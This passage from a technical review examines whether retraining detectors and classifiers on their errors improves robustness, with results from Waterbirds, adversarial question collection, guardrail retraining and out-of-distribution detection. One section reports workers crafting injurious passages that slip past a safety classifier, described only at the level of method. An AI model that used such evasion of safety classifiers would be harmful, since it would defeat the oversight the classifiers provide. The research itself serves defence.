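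*Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* did mine new data, in a search for bio-digester sites in aerial images. Two rounds of reviewers' corrections raised mAP from 0.26 to 0.29 and then to 0.59, on a validation set to which the researchers had added difficult false positives. Average precision for whole sites rose from 0.52 to 0.66 and then to 0.76. The database of known sites also grew from 203 to 352 during this process, so the detector gained real examples as well as hard negatives. No run left out one or the other, so their effects can't be separated.

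### The detection studies side by side

The table sets these experiments against the three requirements. It omits the river-debris work, which added negatives without selecting them.

| Study | Source of the errors | Control | Test shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, pedestrians | Flickers in new video | Longer training; flickers labelled as people | None (same benchmark) | Miss rate 18.78%, against 22.4% with longer training |
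| Jin and colleagues, faces | Flickers in new video | Original detector | Different images and annotation style | Fewer false positives, no consistent overall gain |
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | Missed objects in new-domain video | Confident detections alone, five runs | Web photos to surveillance; clear days to other conditions | Tracking added 0.02 and 0.95 points |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | Training data already fitted | 5,000 random negatives, three seeds | New locations | −0.0045 ± 0.0119 in area; lower calibration error |
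| Zhou and colleagues | Images generated to mislead the detector | Ordinary generated backgrounds | None (random split) | F1 higher by 0.021 to 0.033 |
| Son and colleagues | High-contrast training frames | Easier frames and a random half, three seeds | Separate scenes | No clear advantage |
| *PERSIST* | Rendered events | Same detector without them | Rendered events to natural footage | 8% fewer false positives |
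| Lafarge and Koelzer | Misclassified training examples | None | None (held-out images, same collection) | F1 from 0.561 to 0.818 |
| *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring* | Reviewed false positives in new images | None | None measured separately | mAP from 0.26 to 0.59, with new sites also added |

No experiment in the table retrains on confident errors from unseen data, compares the result with a random control, and tests under shift. The two large gains under a measured shift, about 11 points for pedestrians and 0.38 in area for sonar, came from training on data from the new setting in general. In the same experiments, concentrating on hard examples added at most about one point for pedestrians and too little to measure for sonar. The polyp result suggests that hard negatives can improve a detector several times as much as ordinary ones when the ordinary ones are too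 easy for it to learn from, but only on test images like those in training.

To fill the gap, the sonar experiment would only need to take both the mined and the random patches from missions the model has not trained on. Zimmerman and colleagues plan to mine such data.

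## Experiments with image and text classifiers

A feedback round on a classifier can collect missed targets as well as false alarms, because a classifier labels every input. Several classifier experiments also compare against randomly chosen examples, which most detection experiments did not do. Many classifier experiments study a narrow form of distribution shift, in which the test data contain the same kinds of examples as the source data but in different proportions.

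The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures for testing whether image classifiers can tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so a model can get most answers right by relying on the background. Only 184 of the 4,795 training pictures show a landbird on water, and 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

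### Worst-group accuracy

Label and background together divide the pictures into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\; \Pr(\hat y = y \mid \text{group } g),$$

where ŷ is the model's prediction and *y* the correct label.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary classifier that was right on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy was 72.6%. Its average accuracy was 97.3% when the groups are weighted by their proportions in the training set, and about 86% when they are weighted by their proportions in the test set.

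Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the proportions of the four groups, and no mix of these groups can bring the model's accuracy below it. Accuracy could still be lower on a group that is missing from the data, such as birds photographed on snow.

### Just Train Twice

The method that Liu and colleagues proposed was an early and influential attempt to raise worst-group accuracy without knowing which group each training picture belongs to. It has four steps:

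1. Train a first model on the training set for a limited time.
2. Run it on the same training set and list the examples it gets wrong. This list is the error set.
3. Copy the examples in the error set so that each appears λ times in every pass through the data. All other examples appear once.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged set.

The first model has to stop training early because a network trained for long enough can fit every example, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked best when the first model trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data. The second model also needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters, because importance weighting loses its effect when training runs long.

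The table compares the method with ordinary training and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO trains the model to do better on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
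| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond. Blond men make up 0.9% of its training set, and the ordinary model classified only 47.2% of blond men correctly. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "not" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to label online comments as toxic or harmless, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are more common in the toxic ones.

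Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. If the mix of groups stays as it was in training, an operator who uses the method would get lower overall accuracy.

The method trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues needed them to choose settings such as the length of the first training run and the value of λ. They chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, which is lower than ordinary training achieved on either dataset. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 labelled pictures was enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave only 76.0%. Someone still had to suspect that the background was a problem before labelling it.

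The error set on Waterbirds helps explain the gain. Based on the shares that Liu and colleagues report, it held about 257 pictures, including 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. The last group has the expected background, but waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set. Removing those 136 pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of the benefit came from giving more weight to the rarer class.

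They also replaced each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group. Unlike a fully random control, this kept the proportions of the groups fixed. Worst-group accuracy dropped by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups mattered much more than which pictures the model had got wrong. The test is weak for waterbirds on land, because the error set already contained 49 of the 56 such pictures and a random draw would return mostly the same ones.

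Updating the error set more often did not help. Recalculating it every 10 or 20 passes reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively, while every 50 passes gave 88.6%. Lafarge and Koelzer, who also resampled misclassified training examples, updated their sampling odds only between complete rounds of training. A feedback round normally also keeps the selected set fixed during each retraining run.

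Just Train Twice otherwise differs considerably from retraining on confident errors. It uses every error, even those made with low confidence, and takes them all from data the model has already trained on. It adds no new labels or examples from new conditions.

### Retraining only the last layer

Later methods used separate data for the second stage of training. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trained a network on one part of the training set, retrained its classification layer on another, and reported better results than Just Train Twice.

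The last layer of a network turns the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. A network trained on Waterbirds may compute useful features of both the bird and the background but give the background too much weight in the last layer. If so, retraining that layer can correct the mistake with little computation. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting, retrains on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group, so it needs group labels.

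To avoid that requirement, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, continued training the last layer on a small set selected from the held-out data. In one version, they selected the examples with the highest cross-entropy loss, which are the model's most confident errors because it gave their correct class the lowest probability. In another, they selected the examples on which the fully trained network disagreed most with a copy saved early in training. As a control, they selected examples at random.

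This experiment closely resembles a feedback round on confident errors because it uses errors from unseen data, includes a random control and tests the groups on which the model does worst. In Waterbirds, the held-out data also have a different mix of groups from the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Last-layer training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
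|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate last-layer training | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Random examples | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Most confident errors | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
| Disagreement with the early copy | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Equal numbers from every group | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

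On MultiNLI, retraining on confident errors scored 7.2 points higher than retraining on random examples, but on CivilComments it scored 17.8 points lower. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. Averaged over the four datasets, random selection reached 79.2% and confident errors 77.6%. The comparison isn't exact, because LaBonte and colleagues tuned the size of the selected set, so the two methods may have used different numbers of examples.

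LaBonte and colleagues suggest that selecting by loss picks out the hardest or noisiest examples. The retrained last layer often still misclassified the selected examples, with accuracy on them as low as 0% on MultiNLI. They take this as evidence that the last layer cannot learn such examples unless the features change too. The gain on MultiNLI therefore did not come from classifying those examples correctly.

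Disagreement gave the best average of the selection methods, 81.7%. It also needs labels only for the examples it selects, sometimes as few as 20, whereas finding confident errors requires a label for every held-out example. All the versions still used group labels to choose their settings.

### Errors or balance?

Class balancing alone produced much of the improvement. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on all the held-out data without balancing the classes, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% on CelebA and 57.6% on CivilComments. Sampling the classes equally, without selecting for errors, raised these figures to 73.7% and 80.4%. On MultiNLI, where the three classes are already equally common, balancing made almost no difference (64.6% and 64.7%).

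Balancing the groups helped most where balancing the classes was not enough, adding a further 13.3 points on CelebA and 6.1 on MultiNLI. Complete balance is not essential, though. When LaBonte and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and varied how much came from the worst groups, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced, on average, 67% of the total improvement over ordinary training.

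One of their results seemed to need a different explanation. They trained the network on 95% of the original training set and retrained its last layer on the remaining 5% with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17% on three of the four datasets, even though minority groups were equally scarce in both parts.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer helps. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that training makes the features of each class collapse towards a single point on the training data but not on held-out data. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, keeping the size of each set constant. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the held-out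 set was better balanced than the training set. At a given ratio, it reached about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The correlation between the two methods' accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI.

They say retraining the last layer produced the earlier gain by repairing the damage that the original way of balancing the classes had done to the networks trained on CelebA and CivilComments.

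Hill and colleagues also reinterpreted a method that explicitly favours errors. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer on held-out data and gives each example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and $\beta_y$ is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. At γ = 4, for instance, an example with $\hat p$ = 0.05 has 37 times the weight of one in the same class with $\hat p$ = 0.95. At γ = 0, the method reduces to balancing the classes. Hill and colleagues argue that the extra weight on errors works mainly as a hidden form of group balancing, because the network does worst on minority groups. They allow that the particular examples may matter in a few cases.

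If this is right, an engineer who knows the neglected groups can get most of the benefit by sampling at random within each one. Errors are more useful when the groups are unknown, because a cluster of errors can reveal one. But these experiments only rebalance kinds of examples already in the source data, and rebalancing cannot add night pictures to a collection that has none.

### Questions written to fool a model

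In adversarial data collection, people write new examples and immediately see whether a model gets them wrong. The errors are new to the model, as in a feedback round, but people provoke them deliberately instead of finding them in ordinary use.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether such examples make a model more robust. The task was to answer a question by marking words in a short Wikipedia passage. They randomly assigned workers to write either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool a model. All the workers saw the same passages, wrote five questions for each and received the same basic pay. Those trying to fool a model also earned a 15-cent bonus for each success.

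One of the models was BERT, which Kaushik and colleagues had trained on 23,100 existing questions. Suppose two of the five questions about a passage fooled it. Three equal sets then each received two questions about that passage:

- the two that fooled BERT
- two drawn at random from all five by the writers who were trying to fool it
- two drawn at random from those by the ordinary writers.

The same kind of writer produced the first two sets, so comparing them isolates the effect of selecting errors. The third set shows whether text written to fool the model was better training data than ordinary text.

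Kaushik and colleagues trained models on each set alone and on each set combined with the original questions. The combined training is closest to a feedback round. They tested it on questions like the originals, on new questions that had fooled BERT, and on 12 other question-answering datasets, with sources ranging from biomedical papers to school textbooks. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one. The last two columns are averages over the 12 datasets, with the final column for RoBERTa, a different language model trained on the same questions.

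| Added to the original questions | BERT, original type | BERT, questions that fooled it | BERT, 12 datasets | RoBERTa, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 46.6 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 72.2 | 39.9 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Random questions by the same writers | 72.5 | 38.1 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 72.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 47.7 |

Under distribution shift, retraining BERT on its errors raised its average on the 12 datasets by 9.1 points, but retraining on random questions by the same writers raised it by 13.4 points, and retraining on ordinary questions raised it by 15.2. The errors gave the best result only on other questions that had fooled BERT, where they beat the random questions by 1.8 points. Testing only on new errors of the same kind would therefore have favored the training set that did worst on the 12 datasets.

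Adding the questions that BERT had answered incorrectly to RoBERTa's training data gave worse results than adding nothing. This was not a feedback round for RoBERTa, because the errors were BERT's, but it suggests that keeping an old selected set after replacing the model may be harmful. For both models, adding the random questions gave better results than adding the errors on all 12 datasets.

Selection also changed the subject matter. Of the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 148 began with "when" in the ordinary writers' set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about them fooled it less often, and the training set built from questions that fooled it contained fewer of them. DROP, the exception among the 12 datasets, is consistent with this explanation. Training on adversarial questions often gave better results on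 DROP than training on ordinary ones, and DROP's questions often need arithmetic and were also written to fool a model.

Wrong labels may account for some of the gap. If a worker marks the wrong words as the answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so mislabeled questions will be more common among the errors. Other workers checked about 20% of the questions. The study also counted every answer that overlapped too little with the correct one as an error, whether or not the model was confident.

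### Retrained safety classifiers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone is injured. Workers then tried to write passages that included an injury but got past the classifier. A passage counted only if the classifier's score for injury was below 0.05, so these errors were confident false negatives. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

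They kept the training set at 166,210 passages by removing an ordinary passage for every new one. The original classifier therefore controls for the amount of data, but it is not a full random control, because the added passages came from a different source and far more of them described injuries.

Failures were harder to find in the retrained classifier. Workers using a tool that suggested changes needed 26 minutes on average to find one, up from 13 with the original classifier. Workers without the tool needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The researchers judged that the remaining failures tended to be less blatant.

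Ziegler and colleagues also measured both kinds of error on 100,033 new passages from the usual source, not used for selection. Of the 2,447 injurious passages, the original classifier missed 2 and the three retrained versions missed 3, 2 and 2, so recall stayed at about 99.9%. The false-positive rate was 25.5% for the original and 27.0%, 27.8% and 24.5% after successive rounds of retraining. Retraining did no clear harm on ordinary data, but the original classifier missed so few passages that this test could not have shown an improvement in recall. The evidence for better performance under shift comes from the workers' search times, and those workers used much the same methods as the workers who had supplied the training examples.

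More recent work applies similar loops to guardrails, classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that developers retrain as new kinds of harmful request appear. They keep many of the examples the current version gets wrong and some that it finds easy. They take more of the easy examples from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guardrail already handles well, so that the errors do not skew the training set towards the other class. Dropping the easy examples, or taking more of them from the other class, made the results worse. This supports the theoretical argument for keeping the correct high-scoring cases that a search for errors turns up.

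The developers also train every new version from the same base model on data from all the earlier scenarios, so they can discard a bad round completely. Before deployment, they check the new version's F1 score on the new scenario and its largest drop on any earlier one. F1 can stay steady while false positives rise if recall improves enough to offset them, so an operator needs to see precision and recall separately.

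Some developers deliberately avoid the examples their model gets wrong most consistently. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) had a guardrail classify each training prompt four times. The guardrail was right all four times on 85% of the prompts. The researchers treated prompts with two or three correct answers as difficult and added extra copies of them for a second round of training. They chose this range to separate difficult cases from labelling mistakes, because a prompt the model gets wrong every time could be either. This protects against bad labels but leaves out the most consistent errors, which retraining on confident errors is meant to correct.

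*SafeVision* (2025) describes using errors from the validation set to improve an image guardrail. A second AI model analyses the misclassified images, then the developers revise the dataset and the guardrail's policy and retrain the guardrail. They repeat this process until the results stop improving. Because the validation images influence training, the developers need a separate set to measure false positives and recall.

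The contents of the final test also matter. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that the system with the best results on familiar data did worst on unfamiliar data. When the developers set the classifier's thresholds using only harmful texts, the threshold for crime fell to 0.025 and the classifier flagged 100% of safe texts. This error came from calibration rather than retraining, but retraining a classifier only on harmful texts it had missed could also make it flag too many safe texts.

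Another option is to leave the guardrail alone and train a separate model to predict when it is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests such models on datasets not used to build them. Models that learned from examples in their prompt were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a guardrail's decision was correct than a rule that always trusts the guardrail. Two of the three methods improved accuracy on 11 of 13 unfamiliar datasets, with smaller gains for stronger guardrails. Some of a guardrail's errors must therefore follow patterns that carry over from one dataset to another. Retraining on errors also depends on such patterns, but being able to predict an error does not necessarily make it possible to train the guardrail to avoid it.

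## Experiments on false detections of unknown or absent objects

Suppose a detector is trained on street scenes to detect ten classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic signs, and a horse walks onto the road. The detector should draw no box around the horse, because none of the ten classes fits. But it may label the horse a pedestrian with high confidence, since its training never required it to tell people from horses. Researchers call the horse an out-of-distribution object and the false detection a hallucination. The hallucination is a confident false positive under distribution shift, because the new-domain data contain a class that the source data lacked.

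Many methods for training such errors away build on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed for classifiers in 2019. A classifier has to divide its probability among its *K* known classes even when none of them fits. Outlier exposure adds a collection of images from other classes and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over them:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Bigr].$$

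The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second, weighted by λ, is lowest when every class gets a probability of 1/*K*. With ten classes, an outlier that scores 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others has a second-term loss of 4.15, compared with 2.30 if it scored 0.10 for every class. The method uses every image in the collection, whether or not the classifier was wrong about it, so it does not select confident errors.

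Detectors allow a simpler option because they already learn to return nothing for background. An engineer can add pictures of unknown objects without drawing any boxes, and training then treats everything in those pictures as background.

### Fine-tuning on objects that resemble the known classes

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, tried this with objects chosen for their resemblance to the known classes. Their procedure has four steps:

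1. Ask a language model for categories that look like a known class or are related to it in meaning, but belong to none of the known classes.
2. Collect about 2,000 pictures of these categories from Caltech 256, a set of images that mostly centre on one object.
3. Run a second detector, YOLOE, which can search for any class named in text, and discard every picture in which it finds a known class.
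4. Fine-tune the original detector for 20 passes on its old training data and the new pictures, treating every object in the new pictures as background.

They did not check whether the detector was wrong about these pictures, so the share of confident errors among them is unknown.

The test data first needed correcting because some correct detections, such as those of cars, had counted as errors. Earlier work had used a benchmark of 1,852 images that supposedly contained no known objects, so it counted every detection as false. Wu and colleagues ran a detector that recognises over 500 categories and found 220 known objects in 104 of the images. These objects accounted for about 13% of the detections by a model trained on the PASCAL VOC classes and 14% of those by a model trained on BDD-100K driving scenes.

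They replaced the benchmark with two sets of 1,000 images from OpenImages, a large public collection. The "near" set shows objects similar to the known classes, and the "far" set shows clearly different objects or empty backgrounds. They again used YOLOE to remove images with known objects. If YOLOE missed a person, a correct detection of that person would count as an error. If it mistook a statue for a person, the image would drop out of the test, even though such images are probably the most likely to cause false detections.

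The table gives the total number of false detections on both sets, counting every box with a score of at least 0.25. The filter is a separate program that compares each detection's features with those of known objects and rejects the detection if they are too far apart.

| Detector and source data | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, BDD-100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
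| YOLO, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| RT-DETR, BDD-100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |

Wu and colleagues report that fine-tuning and the filter together cut YOLO's false detections on BDD-100K by 91%. Fine-tuning alone cut them by 84%, and by 48% to 85% in the other five rows of results. For Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, fine-tuning alone did hardly better than the filter. The filter's threshold is set so that it also rejects about 5% of the detections of known objects.

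The test categories did not overlap with those used in fine-tuning, and the test images came from a different collection. For YOLO on BDD-100K, false detections fell by 81% on the near set and by 87% on the far set. Fine-tuning therefore reduced false detections even for objects quite unlike those in the selected set.

Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly, from an mAP of 0.263 to 0.256 for YOLO on BDD-100K. But mAP would not change if fine-tuning simply lowered every score, even though fewer false detections and fewer real objects would then reach the 0.25 threshold. Average confidence on the unknown objects in the near set did fall, from 0.46 to 0.29.

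Recall can fall considerably while mAP changes little. Before fine-tuning Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues added a rule that drops a detection when its background score is higher than its score for any known class. On BDD-100K this lowered mAP by 1.2 points, from 0.264 to 0.252, but lowered recall from 71.6% to 63.9%. They report that the fine-tuned YOLO had about the same recall as before on small and heavily overlapped objects, which the detector already found poorly. A stricter comparison would raise the original detector's threshold until both versions found the same share of real objects, and then count each version's false detections.

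### Whether the resemblance mattered

Wu and colleagues varied how closely the added objects resembled the known classes, but they did not run a random control. In each run, they fine-tuned YOLO on 500 pictures of unknown objects and 2,000 source images on which it had made many errors. They ranked the candidate categories by similarity to each known class, using either the category names or sample pictures, and took the three closest or the three farthest.

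| Added pictures | False detections, near set | False detections, far set | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 770 | 574 | 0.263 |
| Closest by name | 143 | 60 | 0.246 |
| Farthest by name | 226 | 108 | 0.252 |
| Closest by appearance | 233 | 89 | 0.250 |
| Farthest by appearance | 239 | 132 | 0.253 |
| Suggested by a language model | 219 | 93 | 0.251 |

The categories closest by name cut false detections by 85% in total, and the farthest by 75%. When categories were ranked by appearance, the reductions were 76% and 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding unknown objects of any kind, and choosing similar ones added up to 10 percentage points. A random choice of categories would probably fall between the two extremes. The closest categories also lowered mAP more, so part of their advantage may come from the detector reporting fewer objects overall.

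The 2,000 source images in these runs were themselves selected based on errors. In a separate comparison, using this small set instead of the full source data raised false detections from 218 to 233 and lowered mAP from 0.256 to 0.249. The smaller set saves a good deal of computing, but without a run on 2,000 random source images, it is unclear whether selecting by errors works better than selecting at random.

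Another experiment is closer to a feedback round because it starts from a known failure of the detector. Wu and colleagues collected about 1,000 pictures each of horses, monkeys and cattle, which often cause false pedestrian detections. For each animal, they fine-tuned the detector on 100 pictures and tested it on the remaining 900. False detections fell from over 1,000 to about 300 on the horse pictures, and by more than 70% on the monkey and cattle pictures. In a test with 1,500 other horse pictures, fine-tuning on 64 examples removed over 60% of the false detections and fine-tuning on 200 removed over 80%, with little gain beyond that.

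A few hundred examples can thus correct most cases of one recurrent error, at least on pictures from the same collection. But the horse pictures contained no people, so we can't tell from the results whether the detector would still find someone leading a horse across the road.

### Giving unknown objects a class of their own

If a car's object detector has learned to treat a horse as background, it won't warn the car when one is in the way. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) therefore trained detectors to report such objects under an extra class, "unknown".

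They used an image generator to paint unusual objects, such as penguins, into real street scenes, either in place of a car or other known object or on an empty stretch of road. The generator sometimes painted another car, or nothing, instead of the requested object. They used a second detector to check each painted area, tighten the boxes, restore the original image where a known object had reappeared, and remove empty boxes. The main training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 artificial unknowns.

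The table compares a detector trained on this set with one trained on the same scenes without the painted objects. The tests use real photographs.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Found without / with outliers | False boxes without / with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 / 474 | 144 / 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 / 419 | 6,772 / 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 / 1,245 | 3,932 / 2,565 |

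On RoadObstacle, which has small objects on open road, recall rose from 25% to 85%. False and correct boxes both more than tripled, so precision stayed at about 50%. On RoadAnomaly, a set of varied pictures from the web, false boxes fell by 82% and recall dropped by about four points. The first detector had no "unknown" class, so Ilyas and colleagues counted every box it drew as a report of an unknown object. A correct box around an ordinary car could therefore count as false, which may exaggerate the reduction in false boxes. On known classes, mAP fell from 42.2 to 40.6.

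Results were better where the test scenes looked like the training scenes. Ilyas and colleagues point out that RoadAnomaly has unfamiliar camera angles and dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, while their training images had at most three outliers each. They also found that the quality of the outliers' boxes and labels affected performance more than the number of outliers or what they depicted. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that resemblance had a modest effect, although the two groups used outliers for different purposes.

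### Rounds of feedback on unknown objects

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, trained a small network to accept or reject a detector's detections, leaving the detector itself unchanged. Retraining the whole detector each time a new kind of object appears would take a lot of computation and could degrade its existing abilities. The small network takes the detector's internal features for each box and outputs a score that should be high for known classes. People only say whether each object belongs to a known class, without naming it or drawing a box.

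They simulated five training sessions using existing labels. In the smaller experiment, the detector had learned the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, and both known and unknown objects came from COCO. The first session covered 30 unknown classes and each of the next four added six more. Six other classes never appeared in training. The larger experiment moved a detector from COCO to OpenImages, with 60 known classes, 87 unknown ones in training and nine held out.

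Taking known and unknown objects from the same new dataset made the test harder and more realistic. Earlier benchmarks often took known objects from one dataset and unknown objects from another, so a filter could succeed by recognising the dataset. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, one filter trained on artificial outliers accepted 49% of unknown objects in the old setup and 82% in the new one.

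Caldarella and colleagues compared two ways of training the network. One was binary cross-entropy, with known and unknown as the two classes. The other used a contrastive loss, which arranges the network's internal features so that objects from the same side lie close together. For an object with features $z_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)},$$

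where $P_i$ contains the other objects on the same side, sim measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Binary cross-entropy then trains only the last layer, which turns the features into a score.

The table gives the percentage of unknown objects that each version wrongly accepted after the first and last sessions, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of known objects. "Covered classes" means new pictures of the unknown classes that appear in any of the five sessions.

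| Experiment and loss | Covered classes, first / last | Held-out classes, first / last |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, binary | 47.4 / 24.9 | 37.5 / 35.6 |
| COCO, contrastive | 47.8 / 17.9 | 40.4 / 25.0 |
| OpenImages, binary | 75.8 / 53.5 | 64.9 / 50.2 |
| OpenImages, contrastive | 77.0 / 47.9 | 65.6 / 41.5 |

On COCO, four rounds of feedback with the binary loss cut the error on the unknown classes it covered by 22.5 points, but cut the error on held-out classes by only 1.9. The held-out error rose to 42.3% partway through. The network had overfitted to the unknown classes it was shown, and testing only on new pictures of those classes would have missed this.

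Dropout and mixup, a technique that blends training examples, are standard remedies, but they helped little. With them, the binary loss still had an error of 31.2% on the held-out classes, compared with 25.0% for the contrastive loss. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that the binary loss generalises poorly, but their larger experiment, on OpenImages, only partly supports this. There, the binary loss cut the held-out error by 14.7 points. The network had been trained on 87 unknown classes instead of 54, so the greater variety may have made up for some of the loss's weakness.

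These rounds used labels for both right and wrong detections, so overfitting can occur even when nobody selects errors. The experiment has no run that adds the same number of examples from the first session's classes, so it can't show how much of the gain came from new kinds of object. A filter set to accept 95% of known objects also discards the other 5%. Caldarella and colleagues omit this loss when they describe performance on known classes as unaltered, although the detector itself does not change.

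### Moving the threshold instead of retraining

Feedback can also improve a system without changing any network. Vishwakarma, Lin and Korlakai Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, used it only to adjust the score threshold below which an input goes to an expert. Their example is a brain-scan classifier with two classes, Alzheimer's disease and healthy. The system should pass a scan showing any other disease to a doctor, and a false positive occurs when it assigns the scan to one of the two classes instead.

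At the start, every input goes to the expert. The expert's answers show how often each possible threshold would have let an unknown input through. Once a threshold looks safe, the system accepts inputs that score above it, but still sends a random 20% of those for checking. Each unknown input found in these spot checks counts five times in the estimate, to stand for the ones that nobody checked. After each new input, the program chooses the threshold

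$$\hat\lambda_t = \min\bigl\{\lambda : \widehat{\text{FPR}}_t(\lambda) + \psi_t \le \alpha\bigr\}.$$

Here $\widehat{\text{FPR}}_t(\lambda)$ is the estimated share of unknown inputs that score above λ, $\psi_t$ is a safety margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates, and α is the highest acceptable rate, 5% in their experiments. The lowest threshold that meets the condition leaves the expert the least work.

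Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the rate stays below α as long as the unknown inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The margin in their proof was too cautious, so their experiments used a smaller one with constants fitted by simulation. In a simulation where 20% of inputs were unknown, the expert had to label about 1,770 inputs before the program could accept any automatically, and about 14,200 when 2.5% were unknown.

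The guarantee does not cover distribution shift. When the researchers changed the kind of unknown images after 50,000 inputs, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% until the threshold adapted. Basing the estimate only on the most recent 5,000 or 10,000 confirmed unknowns made the threshold adapt faster, but the smaller window left it further from the best value.

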